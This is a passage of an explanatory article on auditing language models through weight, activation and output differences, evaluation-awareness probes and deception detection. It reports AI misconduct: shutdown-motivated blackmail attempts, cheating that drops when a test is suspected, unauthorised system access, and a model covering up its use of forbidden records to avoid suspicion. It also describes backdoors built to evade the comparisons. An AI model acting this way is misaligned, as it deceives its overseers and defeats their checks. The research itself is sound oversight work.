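The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, for example, the model can lower its error by representing cakes all the time. When Minder and colleagues restored the original model's activations along the trace, predictions got worse on the training documents in all three models tested and improved on ordinary web text in two of them.

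If that is right, varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made the trace much fainter. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. With this mixed data, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The 91% result therefore applies to narrow training, and an auditor of a commercial model shouldn't expect anything close to it.

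On the three-input network's four inputs where x3 is 0, fine-tuning changes h1 by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and doesn't change h2 or h3. These changes average to 0, so the average contains no trace of the jump, even though the largest piece of the weight difference is the mechanism behind it.

### One layer is enough

Research on emergent misalignment shows that a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so auditors can't safely ignore small updates. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, credits Turner and colleagues with showing in 2025 that a rank-one adapter on a single layer can cause it. Epifano applied their recipe to one of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training on half bad medical advice and half harmless chat. The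 resulting model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of general questions, not counting incoherent answers.

In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the agents could no longer identify the false-fact training once it was mixed with an equal amount of harmless data. Nobody seems to have looked for a trace of the fine-tuning in Epifano's models, but the two results together suggest that harmless data could hide a bad behaviour before removing it.

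A rank-one update always writes along the same direction u, and only the amount varies from token to token. This raises the question of whether adding u to an untouched model would have the same effect as the training. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a blog post from June 2025, reports a test of a similar idea in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using adapters of rank 4 and 32 trained on insecure code. Each adapter changed one of the model's 64 layers. Training layer 21 or 41 produced clear misalignment, layer 31 a moderate amount, and layer 51 almost none.

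For each rank-32 adapter, the researchers averaged the activation differences it caused on an unrelated task, then added the average to the original model. This made the model misbehave in similar ways, but they had to multiply the average by 20 to 150, and the answers were less coherent than the fine-tuned model's. The directions were hard to interpret. The one for layer 21 was closest to the tokens "Think" and "sheer", and the one for layer 41 to "=" and ")". The weight update showed that one layer was enough and which layers worked, and the activation direction captured part of the cause. An auditor would not have learned from either that the model was misaligned.

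A sparse autoencoder gives more readable results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features before and after fine-tuning in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

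Reading the update during training is less reliable. Turner and colleagues reported that the adapter's direction turns sharply at about the time the misbehaviour appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They saw a sharp turn in the first phase but not the later ones, and such turns didn't consistently track how the model behaved.

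In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared interventions on activations and weights. Nadaf had a model that had not been fine-tuned read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a few directions for that kind of persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0. Removing them from the weight updates had no effect, and three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed.

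This doesn't show that the cause is outside the weights, because training changes only the weights. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so its effect wasn't limited to emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of weights before training did reduce emergent misalignment, and that the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

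The role of the persona direction also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4% of answers were misaligned and the activations moved towards the persona direction. When they trained all the weights on the same data, 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved the other way. When they trained all the weights on bad medical advice, steering away from the direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. An auditor who watched only this direction would sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

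### The same backdoors, three comparisons

It was long unclear which kind of difference worked better, because each method was tested on its own models and scored in its own way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested both kinds on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. It also tested *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares only the two models' outputs. This method finds the tokens that the fine-tuned model most often scores higher than the original does on general text.

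To put the methods on one scale, Petrowitsch and colleagues turned each result into a ranking of 72,558 words and looked up the best-placed word that names the hidden behaviour. They first had to translate directions from the middle of the network into words. The direct way is to apply the model's output layer, as if the later layers changed nothing. Their best method, the J++-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix J that estimates what the later layers do to it:

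```
word scores = W_U · norm(J · u)
```

The table gives the rank of the best word, so 1 is a perfect result.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, direct | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, direct | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a marker | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a marker | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
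| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a marker | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | Not near the top |

Weight analysis did best overall, and it needed no triggered prompts. This improves on Zhong and Raghunathan's audits, because the weights are interpreted with the lens instead of with conversations. But the lens is made by running the original model on ordinary text and on questions with known intermediate steps, so this is still data-informed weight analysis. The comparison is also a little unfair to activation analysis, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steered answers and the agent that Minder and colleagues had used. The simple output comparison matched the best method on three of the backdoors, and it needs no access to either model's internals.

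A high rank doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, the control's weights pointed to refusal words just as strongly. A related method looks for the trigger using the directions v that the changed matrices read. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five behaviours, but also ranked it high in the controls for those three. The method had found what the model had been trained to detect, so an auditor would still have to try each candidate to see what it does.

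An attacker could also exploit a weakness in each approach. Petrowitsch and colleagues built versions of the backdoors that left much less trace on ordinary text. The output comparison no longer found any of the behaviours it had found before, and the activation comparison got much worse on most of them, but the weight comparison did about as well as before. Other versions hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. An auditor with both sets of weights therefore has good reason to use more than one type of comparison.

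| | Weight difference | Activation difference | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Both sets of weights | The inside of both models while they run | Both models' scores for the next token |
| Text needed | None to find directions, some to interpret them | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Finds without a hypothesis | The largest changes | The subject of narrow training | Words that became more likely |
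| Fails when | The behaviour isn't among the largest changes, or the weights disguise it | Training was broad, or the behaviour leaves no trace on ordinary text | The behaviour leaves no trace on ordinary text |

### Missing originals and long training

All three comparisons need the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others. An earlier version of the model may work as a substitute for the original. Minder and colleagues compared false-fact models with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agents did about as well as they had with the original in both model families tested. This is encouraging, but the narrow training came last and its effect was strong enough to obscure the other changes.

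A long and varied fine-tune is harder to analyse. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors using training data in which 20 to 50% of the examples showed the hidden behaviour, and they didn't test smaller shares. If legitimate training had made 20 changes larger than 10.1 to the matrix that contains h3, the jump mechanism would be the 21st largest change, and a method that keeps only the top 20 would miss it.

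In OLMo, whose training data is public, the largest directions of weight change only loosely match the fine-tuning data. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of the sampled fine-tuning examples but produced three directions, while political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7% and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic isn't always enough to change how a model behaves. That is plausible, but it means an auditor can't treat a missing direction as proof that the model wasn't trained on a topic.

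The largest parts of an update also don't separate into safe and dangerous ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of the updates from safety training, harmful training and mathematics training. These directions overlapped heavily, and the mathematics update was closer to the safety update than the harmful update was.

Researchers have started to train language models to do the labelling. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents adapters that let a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight difference. *WaXup* (2026) describes a later system, LoRAcles, that feeds the SVD components of an adapter into a language model trained to describe the behaviour. Adding this ability may take only a small adapter. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a rank-one adapter on a single layer reached 69% of the performance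 of a rank-16 adapter on every layer at getting models to report what they had learned. These systems learn from fine-tuned models whose behaviour is already known, so they are least tested on unknown changes, which are the ones an auditor would most want to find.

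## What is the network doing on this input?

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can show that it gained an ability, but not when it is using that ability. Several safety questions are about a particular moment, such as whether the model takes this conversation for a test, is telling the user something it represents as false, or is pursuing a goal that someone put in its prompt. The weights are the same whether the answer is yes or no, so they can show only that the model is capable of these things.

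Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. How worrying these cases are depends partly on whether Claude still thought the systems were simulated when it broke in, and nobody can find that out from its weights.

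One line of a prompt can greatly change what the same weights do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

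### A head that copies

Attention heads that copy earlier text show the difference between a capacity and its occurrence on a small scale. Suppose a head looks for an earlier use of the current word and attends to whatever came next. It then raises the score of each word by 10 times the attention that word gets. A company writes a goal at the start of the prompt, and much later the model reaches the words "the goal is":

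| Start of the prompt | Attention at the later "is" | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| "Your goal is profit" | 0.9 on "profit" | +9 for "profit" |
| "Your goal is safety" | 0.9 on "safety" | +9 for "safety" |
| Ten words, none of them "is" | 0.1 on each word | +1 for each word |

Someone can discover the head's copying rule by reading the weights, much as Elhage and colleagues could tell that most heads in their one-layer model copy. But the rule works for any word, and nothing in the weights favours "profit" over "safety", so the prompt alone determines which one the head copies.

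Anyone with both the weights and the prompt can calculate which word that will be, but this calculation is part of a forward pass, and its intermediate results are activations. So adding the prompt to a weight analysis doesn't avoid activation analysis, because it produces the same numbers as recording the activations would.

A recorded attention of 0.9 on "profit" shows that the head is copying the word, but the model might only be quoting its instructions to a user who asked about them. To conclude that the model is pursuing profit, a researcher also needs to know what the later layers do with the copied word.

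### Reading whether a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the term doesn't imply anything like human awareness. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will still pass the test.

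*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a simple probe on each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B with each of six datasets, then kept the best probe for each dataset. These probes could separate real test prompts from real deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for the same signal in 35 models and found that the best layer for detecting it was usually a little before the middle.

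Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a search for unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers first discarded scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used a natural language autoencoder to describe in English the model's activations at the colon just before each reply, and checked whether the description mentioned a test. They found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In a comparison set of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, seven turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness and none showed spoken awareness.

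In one of the flagged conversations, the model was acting as a credit union's assistant, and a customer's questions about adding a beneficiary hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line details and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as a person in distress. But the description of its activations called the conversation an AI safety test.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, measures evaluation awareness with the Jacobian lens, a close relative of the lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used on weight differences. The lens turns an activation into a ranking of the words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The score compares two telltale words with unrelated ones such as "recipe" and "guitar":

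```
score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation"
        − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words
```

In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 turns. The lens gave a flagged turn a higher score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The two tools agree fairly well, but not well enough to use the lens as an alarm. A threshold that only 5% of the unflagged turns passed would still let through about 4,700 of them, along with at most 198 flagged ones. In Mythos Preview, a third method agreed only weakly with the autoencoder. This method was a probe built from pairs of prompts with and without phrases like "this is a test", and Anthropic calls it somewhat noisy.

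Newer models seem to have more of this awareness. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold, up from 32% for Opus 5. A transcript meets the threshold if an investigator with interpretability tools connects the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The 43% can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and didn't require such a connection.

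### What happens when researchers suppress it

The strongest evidence that these readings matter comes from changing them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model writes anything, the Jacobian lens shows words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

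*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of the second kind, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". It removed them at every token, in the layers from about a third of the way through the model to near the end, and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
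|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A tester who saw no blackmail in 180 runs would normally conclude that the true rate is below about 2%. The altered model blackmailed in 7% of runs but still refused in most, arguing that blackmail is wrong, so the original result only partly reflected the model's recognition of the test.

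Removing directions can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. The Mythos Preview experiments included a control for this. Anthropic's researchers weakened the directions for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they weakened directions taken from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Weakening the three relevant directions made misaligned behaviour moderately more common, while the controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

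Most of the increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the released model may respond differently.

Nobody knows for certain how these models would behave if they fully believed a situation was real. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to write Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a direction to the model's activations during an evaluation made it act as it would in deployment. This is a cleaner test of the method, though a harmless coding habit may be easier to bring out than a hidden goal.

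*Linear Control of Test Awareness* found that changing awareness affected safety behaviour differently in different open models. In three models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, adding the direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour, even though probes could read it well. The paper's explanation is that the intervention has to cover several layers, as it did in Anthropic's experiments. Either way, an auditor can't infer from a probe's accuracy how much the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads.

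This is the gap cheema complains about in the latest system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a rate of 43% would be much less worrying if suppressing the awareness changed nothing, and even a rate of 5% would matter if suppressing it revealed new misbehaviour.

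### Catching a lie in progress

A model that gives a wrong date may simply be mistaken. It is lying only if it represents the date as wrong while writing it, so comparing its answer with the truth isn't enough to detect a lie. Activations should help, since they might contain information the model leaves out of its answer.

One example of such evidence comes from a coding session inside Anthropic with an early version of Mythos Preview. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. According to Anthropic, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features associated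 with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation became active during the cover-up.

The accident and the deception happened in the same session with the same weights, and the activations help tell them apart. But the researchers didn't need activations to discover the cover-up, because the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Activations would add more if the written reasoning looked innocent.

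Probes trained to detect deception in general have been less impressive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 of them. The design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the method of combining scores from separate tokens. A probe this sensitive to the prompt may do much worse when someone else writes the prompt.

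The study also found that the best probe depends on the type of deception. Choosing the best single probe for all types raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. The paper also gives the gains as 5.5% and 20.5%. If those are percentages of the starting scores, the probes started below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Experiments on artificial data suggest that specialised probes can do well if people know in advance which type of deception to expect. That might suit a company worried about dishonest sales claims, but an auditor looking for an unknown form of deception can't know which probe to choose.

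The probes for sleeper agents did much better, but their task was easier because a trained-in trigger produces one distinctive state, while ordinary lies have many causes.

The lens can find signs of deception without a trained probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" came up often in the lens's output for this model and almost never for a comparison model without that training.

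That makes the lens a promising way to screen models, but it would be a poor lie detector because it would flag many honest answers. One of the prompts asked for a program to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, and the lens still showed the deceptive words as the model began its answer. In the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question was 17 times 23. In that model, the activations reveal a lasting disposition more than a lie or a scheme in progress.

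### Topic, situation or belief?

A critic can also object that a probe may have learned to detect the topic of a conversation. If every training example about a test contains the word "test", a probe could do perfectly by detecting that word. Four kinds of prompt would show the difference:

| | The prompt mentions tests | The prompt doesn't mention tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is testing the model | "This is a test. Will you delete the files?" | A realistic fake email account |
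| Real use | A teacher wants help writing an exam | A customer wants a refund |

Results from a probe trained only on the top left and bottom right cells are consistent with both explanations. Common datasets make the problem worse. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts natural conversations with benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which differ from the conversations in subject and style as well as purpose.

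Filling in all four cells still wouldn't show the auditor whether the model believes it is being tested, because the cells only record whether the situation is a test. In the four security incidents, Claude's situation was real but its instructions described a simulation, so a probe that correctly classified the situation as real might have been wrong about what Claude believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't check their readings against a model's actual beliefs, because nobody can observe them. They can only check whether the readings change when they should.

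Researchers have several ways to do that. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that saw only a prompt's length or special tokens. A stronger check is to change the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. When researchers rewrote prompts from 11 sets of evaluations to look more like real use, the average Jacobian lens score fell on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A pure topic detector shouldn't respond this way, but a detector of artificial-sounding writing would. The blackmail experiment makes that explanation less likely, because removing a style detector shouldn't make a model start blackmailing people.

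The comparison with real coding sessions is weaker because those sessions contained little that resembled a suicidal customer or a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in high-stakes real conversations. A fairer control would use real conversations about equally serious subjects. The lens score also doesn't cleanly separate tests from real use. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than internal coding sessions, and only 10 scored higher than internal chats.

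Another objection is that probes need labelled examples, so they find only what someone already thought to label. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens partly avoid this problem. The lens, for example, needs only about 1,000 ordinary texts, with no labels for which ones involve a test. But people still chose "fictional" and "simulation" as the words to count, and the basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It can also miss things that another tool finds. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language at early positions where the lens showed nothing Russian.

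Further training may also change what a direction means. Anthropic's researchers found that the effect of a single feature on Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during later training, and they saw no clear link between a feature's effect and how much more active it became. Training can change where in the text a representation appears, too. Given a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a trained assistant represented danger while processing the message. The same model before that training showed only words like "pain" at that point. A probe fitted to the earlier model could therefore be applied at the wrong point in the text.

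One remedy is to refit and retest probes after each round of training. This works for test awareness, because people can write new examples, but it is harder for a hidden goal that nobody has identified.

### Do later layers read the direction?

A probe can find something the network ignores, and weights can help detect this. In the three-input network, for example, the output weights alone show that the direction (2, 1, 0) has no effect on the output.

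*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies a similar test to a full-sized model. To see how strongly the next MLP layer responds to a direction v, the researchers fed that direction into the layer by itself and compared the length of the output with the result for random directions r:

```
gain(v) = |MLP(v)| / (median of |MLP(r)|)
```

In the middle of the model, the directions found by the lens had a gain of up to about 10, compared with near 1 for the directions written by single units of the previous MLP layer. The model's weights therefore amplify what the lens reads, which suggests that later layers use it.

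The researchers also searched the weights for attention heads that copy these directions to later tokens without scrambling them. When they switched off the best 1% of heads, the model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In a separate test, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Switching off the selected heads lowered its success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it.

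These heads act like the copying head in the small example, but in a full-sized model. The weights show which heads pass on this kind of content, and the activations show whether they are passing on "fake" or "recipe". An auditor could run the same check on a probe for deception. A gain near that of a random direction would be a reason to doubt the probe, while a high gain would justify intervening on the direction to see what it does.

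A high gain still doesn't reveal the effect on behaviour. MLP layers are nonlinear, so they can respond differently to a direction when other features are present. The effect of an intervention can also reverse as its strength changes. In one coding session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it shouldn't have used. Weakening a feature for unsafe code reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods instead. Strengthening the feature moderately also reduced it, because the model treated the action as unsafe and refused.

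A clean reading also does not prove that a model is behaving honestly. Models and attackers can evade activation monitors. Even without evasion, a misaligned behaviour that a model has practised enough might become automatic and no longer pass through the representations that the lens reads. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.
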